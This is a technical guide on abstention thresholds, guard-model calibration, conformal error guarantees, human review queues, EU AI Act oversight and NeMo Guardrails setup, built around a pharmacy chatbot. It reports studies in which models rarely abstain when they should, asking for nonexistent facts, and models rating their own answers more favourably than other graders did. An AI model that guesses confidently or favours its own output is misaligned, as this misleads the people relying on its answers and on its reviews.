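On a test set that is half harmful, the same guard's flags would be correct 97% of the time. With the costs above, the system should block a flagged message that is 97% likely to be harmful, but send one that is 23% likely to be harmful to a pharmacist. Blocking all 3,870 flagged messages would cost 29,700 a day in false alarms, while reviewing them would cost 7,740, if there are enough pharmacists.

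The chance that an unflagged message is harmful also depends on how common harmful messages are. At the pharmacy it is 0.1%, so unflagged messages can safely go through. On the balanced test set it would be 9%, high enough to send them all to review. Anyone who calibrates a guard on balanced data and copies the thresholds to live traffic will make the wrong decision for both flagged and unflagged messages.

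The pharmacy can also work out how accurate a guard would have to be before it could block messages on a flag alone. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* rearranges the same formula to give the minimum ratio of the share of harmful messages caught to the false-alarm rate. For 80% of flags to be correct when 1% of messages are harmful, that ratio must be at least 396. This guard catches 90% of harmful messages with a 3% false-alarm rate, a ratio of 30. If it still caught 90%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.23%.

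#### Several checks in a row

False alarms also add up across checks. If five independent checks each flag 2% of acceptable messages, 90.4% of those messages (0.98⁵) pass all five. The other 9.6%, about 9,500 a day, get at least one flag. To keep the combined rate at 2%, each check could flag only about 0.4% of acceptable messages.

Real checks are rarely independent. If all five wrongly flagged the same messages, the combined false-alarm rate would stay at 2%, and if their errors never overlapped, it would be 10%. The pharmacy should measure the rate for the whole sequence instead of calculating it from the rates that vendors publish. False alarms also add up over long conversations. With one check at 2% and independent errors, a customer who sends 20 acceptable messages has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

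### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A threshold for abstention is easier to enforce if the model answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it guesses a date, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper shows that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

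Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30, gets 3 right and scores 73. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though it gave 27 wrong answers and the first gave none.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence target *t*, state it in the test's instructions, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. The expected score for answering is then

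$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*, so a model gains from answering only if its chance of being right exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for 0.75, which seems to be a mistake.) With a target of 0.75, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, while the guessing one drops to −8.

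This is Chow's rule expressed as exam scoring. Compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − *t*). At a target of 0.95, the ratio is 1 to 20, the same as the pharmacy's costs of 5 and 100. The pharmacy could therefore compare candidate models by deducting 19 points for each wrong answer. Plain accuracy corresponds to a target of zero because it scores a wrong answer the same as no answer.

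Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They therefore doubt that more hallucination tests will help as long as the tests developers compete on still reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

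The proposal includes the target in the instructions because models can't otherwise know how cautious to be, and a model whose caution suits one hidden penalty will do badly under another. The code review result suggests that models may respond poorly to such instructions, at least until developers train them with this kind of scoring. That doesn't undermine the proposal, which is about what to reward. But for a system already in use, the pharmacy is better off applying the threshold outside the model.

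### Setting a target error rate instead of costs

The harm done by errors and abstentions can be very hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver, where it is hard to compare the harm of an unnecessary handover with that of a missed one. The paper's method starts instead from the highest selective risk the user will accept, then looks for the threshold that lets the classifier decide as many cases as possible within that limit.

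The risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between the two. To draw it, software sorts labeled cases by confidence and calculates, for each possible threshold, the share of cases above it and the error rate among them. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's error rate was about 6.5% when it classified every image. The table gives four points near the classifier's curve, measured on images not used to choose the threshold.

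| Highest acceptable error rate | Coverage | Error rate on decided images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

Abstaining on a fifth of the images cut the error rate by a factor of about seven. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, the method kept the error rate below 2% while answering for almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. Reducing errors this much by abstaining depends on a confidence score that is good at ranking wrong answers below correct ones.

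*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the reverse approach, which fixes the coverage and minimizes the error rate. This suits a pharmacy whose reviewers can read only so many cases a day.

### One calibration, step by step

A threshold that gave 4% errors on past cases might give 6% on new ones, because the 4% was partly luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a procedure that allows for this. Suppose the pharmacy wants to be 95% sure that at most 5% of the answers it gives are wrong.

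1. Staff collect 1,000 past questions at random, leaving out any that they used to build the system.
2. The assistant answers each question, and the software records a confidence score. The score can come from any of the methods described earlier, and it doesn't have to be calibrated.
3. A pharmacist marks each answer right or wrong.
4. Before looking at these marks, staff choose five candidate thresholds. They divide the 5% risk of being misled equally among them, so each gets 1%.
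5. For each threshold, the software counts the answers that score at or above it and how many of those are wrong. It then calculates an upper bound for the true error rate.
6. The pharmacy adopts the lowest threshold whose upper bound is no higher than 5%. If there isn't one, the assistant can't meet the target.

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
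| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.90 | 550 | 9 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 20 | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 0.70 | 820 | 33 | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 54 | 6.0% | 8.1% |

The upper bound in these made-up results is a Clopper-Pearson bound. For the threshold of 0.80 it is 4.7%, which means that if the true error rate were 4.7%, there would be only a 1% chance of 20 or fewer mistakes in 700 answers. The pharmacy therefore adopts this threshold, and the assistant answers about 70% of questions. At the threshold of 0.70, the observed error rate is 4.0%, but 820 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 5%.

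Dong and Shinnou also tried a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, which adds a margin that depends only on the number of answers. In the pharmacy's example, it gives 8.6% for the threshold of 0.80 and more than 5% for all the others, so the pharmacy would conclude that it could not meet the target. The more exact bound is a better choice because it takes only one more line of code.

#### How well the procedure worked

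Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten sampled answers as the score. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 11.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a 5% error target and the exact bound, it answered 71.6% of the questions and got 4.2% of those wrong, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. With the Hoeffding bound, they found no acceptable threshold in 52 of the 100 splits. They graded answers with an automatic similarity measure, so these error rates are approximate.

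A strict target is unattainable with a weak model. Vicuna-13B was wrong on 34.7% of a set of commonsense questions, and in 86 of 100 divisions of the data no threshold met the 5% target. In the other 14, the average error rate was 5.5%, above the target. The guarantee may still hold, because it covers every run of the procedure, including those that return no threshold. But when a target is barely attainable, the few thresholds that pass probably do so by luck. A pharmacy that repeatedly collected new data until a threshold passed would lose the guarantee entirely.

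Dividing the 5% among the candidate thresholds keeps the guarantee valid when several are tried. Dong and Shinnou skip this step in their experiments, as does the routing method in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Both papers justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, in which software starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first one that fails. However, their printed algorithms keep checking thresholds after a failure. This makes their guarantees weaker than stated, though probably only slightly, because neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same cases.

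Verifying a very low error rate takes a lot of data. The routing paper calculates that if none of 300 accepted cases is wrong, the true error rate is below 0.76% with 90% confidence. To be 95% sure of an error rate below 0.1%, the pharmacy would need about 3,000 accepted answers with no mistakes.

### What a guarantee covers

The guarantee above limits the share of wrong answers among those the assistant gives. Other methods offer guarantees that sound similar but limit something else.

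Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, so questions the system declines count in its favor. ("Conformal" methods use a set of labeled cases to make guarantees without assuming anything about the shape of the data.) With *n* labeled questions and a limit of α, the system uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

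$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

In the pharmacy's table, a threshold of 0.70 gives 34/1,001, or 3.4%, which is within the 5% limit, while a threshold of 0.60 gives 5.5%, which exceeds it. This method therefore answers 82% of questions, compared with 70% for the other method, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a system that answered 5 questions out of 100 and got all 5 wrong would also meet the 5% limit.

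The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. If many pharmacies each calibrated a system this way, their average rate would be within the limit, but any one of them might exceed it because it drew a misleading sample. In exchange, the method needs only a tiny safety margin. With a 5% limit, it can work with as few as 19 labeled questions.

It also avoids a difficulty with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers, but it can increase the error rate. If 1 of 10 answers is wrong and a higher threshold removes five correct ones, the rate rises from 10% to 20%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the search may therefore fail to find a threshold that meets the target.

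In the paper's own tests, the confidence score was the model's estimate of how many of ten additional answers agreed with its first one. On puzzles about where people were at certain times, with a 10% limit on wrong answers and 3,200 labeled questions, Gemini Pro answered 8.2% of questions wrongly and declined 11.7%. A score based on the probability of the answer's text did about as well on short trivia answers but considerably worse on the longer answers to these puzzles.

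#### Guarantees for cascades and routers

In a cascade, the pharmacy may care less about the absolute error rate than about whether the small model does as well as the large one would. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies a small model on a local device that can escalate to a large model in a data center. Each model returns a set of possible labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For every input, the software tests whether the small model's set is good enough and escalates if the evidence is too weak. The method guarantees that, on average, at least a chosen share of the sets the small model returns without escalating reach the required probability.

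However, that probability comes from the large model. If the large model is confidently wrong about a drug interaction, a small model that agrees with it passes the test. The guarantee covers only agreement with the large model, so the pharmacy would still have to check the large model against the facts.

The routing paper limits the share of violations among cases sent to the small model. A violation is a case where the small model's error, measured against the correct answer, exceeds the large model's by more than a set tolerance. The tests used decision trees and random forests on tables of numbers, not language models. In one setting, the small model was acceptable on 66% of cases and the limit on violations was 20%. The router's score was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.57, but the router could still send 24% of cases to the small model within that limit. When the small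 model had to do at least as well as the large one, the router sent it nothing. With this kind of guarantee, a weak score reduces the number of cases the small model can handle, but the limit on violations still holds.

### Exchangeability and averages

All these guarantees assume that the labeled cases and the future ones are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change the probability of seeing them. In practice, if someone shuffled a new question in with the 1,000 labeled ones, nothing about it should show that it was the new one.

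This assumption could fail for the pharmacy in several ways. Staff might label only the conversations that led to complaints. A new medicine could come on the market, or the supplier could update the model. Attackers can look for inputs that get high confidence scores, so a guarantee based on data from ordinary customers doesn't apply to those inputs. The bounds in the step-by-step example also require the cases to be independent, and ten questions from one conversation carry less information than ten questions from ten customers.

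The calculation can't detect when the assumption has failed, as it did when *Bigger or Cheaper?* applied a threshold set on clear images to images with glare. The pharmacy therefore needs to keep labeling a small random sample and recalibrate when the error rate changes.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers are in English and 3% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are in Polish and 20% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.7%, within the 5% limit, but the rate for Polish answers is four times the limit. Huang and colleagues note that without further assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee the chosen probability for each individual input. Some methods give a guarantee for each group, but someone has to name the groups in advance and collect enough labeled cases from each.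 If the pharmacy's 700 accepted answers included 70 in Polish, the upper bound on that group's error rate would be 6.4% even if all 70 were right.

For a guard model, the most important groups are harmful and acceptable messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, a guard that allows everything has an error rate of 1%, so it would meet a 5% limit while missing every harmful message. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* therefore calibrates each class separately. This takes many more labels. To be 95% sure that a guard misses less than 5% of harmful messages, the pharmacy needs at least 59 labeled harmful examples, and the guard must catch all of them. Finding that many in a random sample would mean reading about 5,900 messages.

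## Abstention and human review in high-stakes use

Many developers leave abstention to the model by writing an instruction such as "If you are not sure, say so" instead of setting a threshold in software. In tests on medical tasks, models given this option have mostly answered anyway. Handing cases to a person is also difficult, because reviewers have limited time and may decide differently if they know a model abstained.

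### Whether models abstain when they should

For *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built the MedAbstain benchmark from multiple-choice medical questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini removed essential details, and one with both changes. The researchers measured uncertainty with a conformal method, which counts how many options a model must list for the right answer to be among them 90% of the time.

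Adding the option to abstain raised models' uncertainty much more than removing essential details did, although missing details are a better reason to be uncertain. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning hardly changed how often models abstained, and turning on the thinking mode of Qwen models made them abstain slightly less.

Human annotators then checked a sample of the questions with missing details and judged that abstaining was right in 77.55% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time, and Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. But if a model had abstained at random, about 78% of its abstentions would have been right. The three percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, with the model abstaining on 5 of the 38 that called for it and 2 of the other 11. These results don't suggest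 that the model chose well when to abstain, though the sample is too small to prove that it chose badly.

#### How the wording of the option changes its use

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical exam questions from India and the United States and on difficult real cases from a medical journal. They replaced the correct answer with an abstention option and left three wrong answers beside it, so a model guessing at random would pick the abstention option 25% of the time.

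On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" just over half the time. It chose the option 25% of the time when it was worded "I don't know" and 20% of the time when it was worded "I need assistance". Most of the other models also chose "None of the Above" most often and "I need assistance" least often.

The researchers also offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together and told the models to pick "I don't know" if uncertain. Across the three datasets, the models picked "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases on average and a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 picked "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases, but listing the option changed its other choices unpredictably. When it reasoned step by step, adding the option raised its error rate by 7 percentage points on the American exam questions and lowered it by 6 points on the journal cases.

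The wording may matter partly because the options differ in meaning. "None of the Above" is the correct answer to these questions, and "I don't know" doesn't fit when a model has confidently ruled out three diagnoses. That difference doesn't justify the wrong answers. For the pharmacy, an option such as "The leaflets do not answer this question" might work better than "I need help", but the pharmacy would have to test both on its own questions.

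The researchers define the "humility deficit" as the gap between a model's accuracy when the right answer is present and how often it abstains when that answer is absent. They found that the deficit generally grows with model size. Some of that growth is expected because a tiny model that guesses has low accuracy, so the gap can widen simply because larger models answer more questions correctly.

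Newer general-purpose models did better in a similar test. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), replacing the correct option with "none" lowered the accuracy of eight such models by 8.5 to 16.4 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, fell from 78.6% to 68.4%. Three medical models lost between 21 and 55 points, and the accuracy of the smallest, MedGemma-4B, fell to 4.7%.

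A "none" option can receive more probability when the model is right than when it is wrong. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, trained a model for medical images that was much better calibrated than a comparable text-generating model. When they added "none" to its options, "none" received an average probability of 40% on decisions the model got right and 17% on those it got wrong. They have no explanation for this.

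#### Doctors and models as graders

Doctors abstain more often as questions get harder. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models graded short answers to 3,800 medical questions. Graders could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never did.

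Gemini 3 Flash still graded nearly as well as a physician. It agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 87.8% of answers, while individual physicians agreed with the majority of their colleagues on 88.3%. All graders saw a reference answer, so a model with broad medical knowledge may have had little reason to abstain.

If a pharmacy wants a model to review doubtful answers before a person does, that model should come from a different family than the assistant's, because models may favor their own answers. Four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them more favorably than unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points.

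### Asking for a missing fact

Sometimes one more fact would settle the question, as with the pregnant customer who asked about aspirin. Yang and Wu's *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) let models make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or hand the case to a clinician.

The models saw each of 50 synthetic patients four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recorded facts, for a total of 200 cases. They weren't told how much was missing. If a model chose to ask a question, it picked one from a list, received the recorded answer, and then had to make a diagnosis or hand over the case.

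In 137 of the 200 cases, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all make the same choice. When given 75% of the facts, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the facts.

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same cases with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. The counts below are calculated from the totals and differences they report.

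| Result for Qwen | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The extra choice led to 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only 2 fewer wrong ones. Some of the loss probably comes from the 25 complete cases in which Qwen output requests for facts that did not exist and so never gave a diagnosis. A real service would need a rule for unanswerable requests, such as handing the case to a person.

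The questions Qwen generated were not clearly better than random ones either. In 105 cases, the researchers compared the effect of the answer to Qwen's question with that of a fact drawn at random from the same list. Qwen then made a diagnosis 68% of the time after the answer and 57% of the time after the random fact, but these diagnoses were about equally accurate, at 65% and 67%. For common topics, the pharmacists could write the follow-up questions in advance.

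The dataset doesn't record which choice was best in each case, so a model that hands over many cases may be overcautious or may be right to do so.

### Learning which verdicts to escalate

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small statistical model to select content moderation cases for human review. A language model first gives each text or video one of four labels: it does not break the rule, it breaks the rule, the evidence is inconclusive, or the rule itself is unclear. The statistical model combines this label with token probabilities and the language model's stated confidence to estimate the chance that the label is right. If the estimate is too low, the system sends the case to a person.

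The company can use the two labels for doubt to decide whom to involve. The researchers suggest sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with an unclear rule to improve the policy. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist on duty would handle "the customer hasn't said which medicine", and whoever writes the rules would handle "our rules don't mention medicines for pets".

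In one test, GPT-4o-mini got 150 of about 900 text items wrong. The combined estimate separated the errors from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the gap between the two most probable tokens. It also led to 148 escalations instead of 331. Results on videos were mixed, and for some language models the combined estimate was no better than a single signal.

The cost savings are less convincing. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers report a cost of $38 with the combined estimate, $132 with the token gap and $127 with no escalation at all. They use the formula

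$$C = c_{\text{mis}}\,\text{FP} + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{mis}})\,\text{TN} + c_{\text{rev}}\,\text{FN}$$

where FP is the number of wrong verdicts the system accepts, TN the number of wrong verdicts it escalates, and FN the number of correct verdicts it escalates. An undetected error costs $c_{\text{mis}}$, and a review costs $c_{\text{rev}}$, about 0.64 times as much.

An escalated error should add only the cost of one review to the total. The formula also subtracts the cost of the error that the review prevented, even though that cost was never added. For example, if an undetected error costs 1, a review costs 0.64, and the system escalates ten errors and nothing else, the reviews cost 6.4 but the formula gives −3.6.

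Without the subtraction, the reported figures imply costs of about $123 for the combined estimate and $219 for the token gap, compared with $127 for no escalation. Both methods catch about 100 of the 150 errors, so the benefit of the combined estimate is that it needs fewer than half as many reviews. Even then, escalation saves only about $4, because a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. Under the cost rule for abstention (Chow's rule), a review at that price is worthwhile only if the verdict has less than a 36% chance of being right.

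### How reviewers respond when a model abstains

Calculations like these usually assume that a person decides an escalated case as if no model had been involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing, and chose treatments.

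The clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly split the clinicians into two groups. One group saw all the predictions of an AI model. For the other group, the software replaced 28 of the model's 135 predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers had picked those 28 by hand because the model's accuracy on them was only about 10%. No real confidence score would find errors so reliably, but picking them by hand let the researchers study the clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the score.

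The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions that those 28 predictions covered.

| Result | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Disease diagnosed when absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
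| Disease missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Clinicians who knew that the model had abstained missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant difference. They also missed more diagnoses (46% compared with 39%), but that difference was not significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of both changes.

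The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this weakness. Withholding the wrong predictions cut unnecessary treatments from 55% to 41% but left missed treatments about the same. Clinicians made fewer errors overall when the model abstained than when it showed them its wrong predictions, so Tang and Chen overstate the result when they cite the study as evidence that deferral "relocates error rather than removing it".

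When the model abstained on a disease, some clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, although they had to pass a quiz question on this point. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 among the rest. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

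Hand-off worked better in a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues, which Jabbour and colleagues describe. Participants looked for animals in wildlife-camera photographs, and having the model defer reduced the harm from its bad advice. The model gave either its whole opinion or none, which is similar to the pharmacy handing over an entire conversation. But a pharmacist who receives a report on five possible drug interactions, with one left blank, is in much the same position as the clinicians.

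### When there are more cases than reviewers

Suppose the pharmacy's staff can review 2,000 messages a day. If 100,000 messages arrive each day, the system can escalate at most 2% of them, regardless of the cost rule. At two minutes each, those reviews take about 67 hours, enough work for nine pharmacists.

In the earlier example of rare harm, a guard flagged 3,870 messages a day, 23% of them harmful, and the cheapest policy was to review them all. If staff can read only 2,000, the system must allow or block the other 1,870. At the same costs as before (200 for a harmful message let through, 10 for an acceptable one blocked and 2 for a review), blocking is the cheaper automatic action, at an average of 7.67 each. The daily cost is then

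$$2{,}000 \times 2 + 1{,}870 \times 7.67 \approx 18{,}350$$

compared with 7,740 for reviewing everything. Each additional review would save 5.67, so the pharmacy should add reviewers as long as an extra review costs less than 7.67.

With calibrated scores, the pharmacy can also choose which messages to review. A review saves the cost of the cheaper automatic action, minus the review's own cost of 2.

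| Chance of harm | Cheaper automatic action | Its average cost | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Allow | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | Block | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 25% | Block | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | Block | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 75% | Block | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Reviews save the most on messages with about a 5% chance of harm. Sorting the queue by how close scores are to 50% would put those messages far down the list. To stay within the daily limit, the software can use a review cost higher than the real one. At a cost of 5, it escalates messages with a chance of harm between 2.5% and 50%, and at a cost of 8, only those between 4% and 20%. Staff can raise this cost until the expected number of reviews falls to 2,000.

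When a review queue receives even slightly more cases than staff can clear, the wait soon becomes too long for urgent questions. If 2,500 cases arrive each day and staff clear 2,000, then after a week 3,500 are waiting, and a new case waits almost two days. The order in which staff review cases then matters a great deal. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how Meta ranks posts for human review by how many people are likely to see them, how severe the violation seems and how long the review will take. The pharmacy would put a possible overdose ahead of a question about a refund.

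A language model can also shorten the queue for human review. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes having a model screen reports before reviewers see them when most reports are harmless, provided that it passes on enough of the harmful ones. Another proposal is to have the model check the reviewers' work and send a case to more people if it confidently disagrees with a reviewer. Such checks are worthwhile because reviewers can disagree, as pairs of physicians in the German study did on about 16% of answers.

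Lawyers are also short of time when they have to find the relevant documents in a large collection. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, lawyers read the most important ones first, and their decisions improve the ranking. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) applied this method to two content moderation datasets and found substantial savings over reading posts in no particular order. This result concerns only the order of reading. The experiments by Jabbour and Bondi tested what people decide after a model abstains, but they involved clinicians and wildlife photographs, and lawyers or loan officers might respond differently.

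### What a written abstention policy should settle

A written policy tells staff and developers what happens to a doubtful case, and lets them check later whether it did happen. The pharmacy's policy for medicine questions might contain these rules, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Item | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Topics | The policy covers doses, side effects, interactions, pregnancy and children. It does not cover opening hours or deliveries. |
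| Thresholds | The assistant answers alone if its calibrated confidence is above 0.95. Possible overdoses go to a pharmacist at any score. |
| Fallback message | "I can't answer this reliably. A pharmacist will reply within four hours. If you may have taken too much, call emergency services now." |
| Who takes over | The pharmacist on duty takes the case, or a named deputy if the queue is full. |
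| Time limits | Urgent cases get a reply within 10 minutes and others within four hours. After that, the case goes to the deputy and any order stays on hold. |
| Logging | The software records the message, score, threshold, model version, reason for abstaining, reviewer's decision and time taken. |
| Review | Each week a pharmacist checks 200 answers that the assistant gave alone and 50 escalated cases. Staff check the thresholds again whenever the supplier changes the model. |

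The pharmacist needs a different message from the one the customer sees. Clinicians who saw "The model defers to you" had to work out what the missing prediction meant. A clearer note might read: "The software did not check these two medicines together. This does not mean that the combination is safe." Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a note, so the pharmacy should check whether it reduces missed problems. Hiding the assistant's draft answer until the pharmacist has reached her own view may also help, since clinicians did worst when they saw the model's wrong predictions.

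If a reviewer misses the deadline, the safe default depends on the topic. Keeping an order on hold is sensible if the prescription may be forged, but it could be dangerous if the customer is about to run out of insulin, so the policy needs an exception for such medicines. The advice to call emergency services has to go out at once, because someone who has taken an overdose can't wait for a reviewer.

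The log should record why the assistant abstained. If many cases are labeled "rule unclear", hiring more pharmacists won't help until someone clarifies the rule.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, human oversight can also be a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, an organization that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

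Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output, so a system that escalates only some cases can comply. But review by a pharmacist who has only a few seconds per message, or who has no power to overrule the software, would hardly count as effective oversight.

Whether these duties apply to the pharmacy depends on what its assistant does. Philipp and colleagues note that clinical AI may fall under the Act's high-risk rules and may also be subject to the EU's medical device law. An assistant that gives opening hours would probably not be high-risk, while one that advises individual patients on treatment might be.

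The Act originally applied the high-risk rules to most such systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Companies should confirm which dates now apply to their kind of system.

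## NeMo Guardrails: programming the sequence of checks

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA for enforcing a written policy. It sits between the customer and the language model, where it runs a sequence of checks, called rails, and acts on the results. The developer chooses the checks, which can be NVIDIA's own, other companies' products or guard models such as Llama Guard.

### Five places to attach a rail

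NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* sorts rails by when they run.

| Rail | When it runs | A use in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A message arrives | Mask a phone number |
| Dialog | The software has worked out what the customer wants | Send pregnancy questions to a pharmacist |
| Retrieval | The leaflet search has finished | Remove a patient's name from a passage |
| Execution | Before or after the developer's own code runs | Require a login before a prescription lookup |
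| Output | The model has written an answer | Compare the answer with the leaflets |

Developers turn on input, retrieval and output rails by listing them in a configuration file. Small mistakes in that file can leave the assistant unprotected. If someone types `flowz` instead of `flows` under the input rails, the software logs a warning and runs without the input rails. Adding a `rails.execution` section enables nothing, because execution rails work through the developer's own code.

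### Colang and stored examples of intent

Dialog rails use Colang, a language that NVIDIA designed for describing conversations. It mixes plain English with elements of the programming language Python. The developer writes a few example messages for each kind of request, then a flow that lists what should happen next:

```
define user ask about medicine in pregnancy
  "Can I take ibuprofen while pregnant?"
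  "Which painkillers are safe for my baby?"
  "I'm expecting. Can I use this cream?"
```

define bot pass question to pharmacist
  "A pharmacist needs to answer this and will reply here."

define flow pregnancy questions
  user ask about medicine in pregnancy
  execute notify_pharmacist
  bot pass question to pharmacist
```

Customers will rarely use the exact words of an example. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* explains how the software finds the right flow for a new message. The software compares embeddings to find the five stored examples closest to the message, then puts them in a prompt with their labels. From this prompt, the language model generates a label for the new message. If the label belongs to a flow, that flow determines the next step. Otherwise, the software looks up the five most relevant flows and prompts the model to propose a step.

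The model writes a label without a confidence score, so a doubtful match looks the same as a clear one. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the toolkit, tested the matching on 231 messages from bank customers with 77 different intents. The best model labeled 77% of the messages correctly. Its accuracy fell to 65% with only three stored examples per intent and to 50% with one. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 38%, partly because it worded its labels differently. Its score rose to 73% when the software also accepted labels with a similar meaning.

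Those models are now obsolete, and current ones would probably do much better. Still, the pharmacy should have another protection for pregnant customers, because the safety rule works only when the label is right.

### One request through a short configuration

The pharmacy's configuration file might contain these lines, with the prompts for the checks in a second file:

```yaml
models:
  - type: main
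    model: gpt-4o
    engine: openai
  - type: content_safety
    model: nvidia/llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-content-safety
    engine: nim

rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on input
      - content safety check input $model=content_safety
  output:
    flows:
      - self check facts
      - content safety check output $model=content_safety
```

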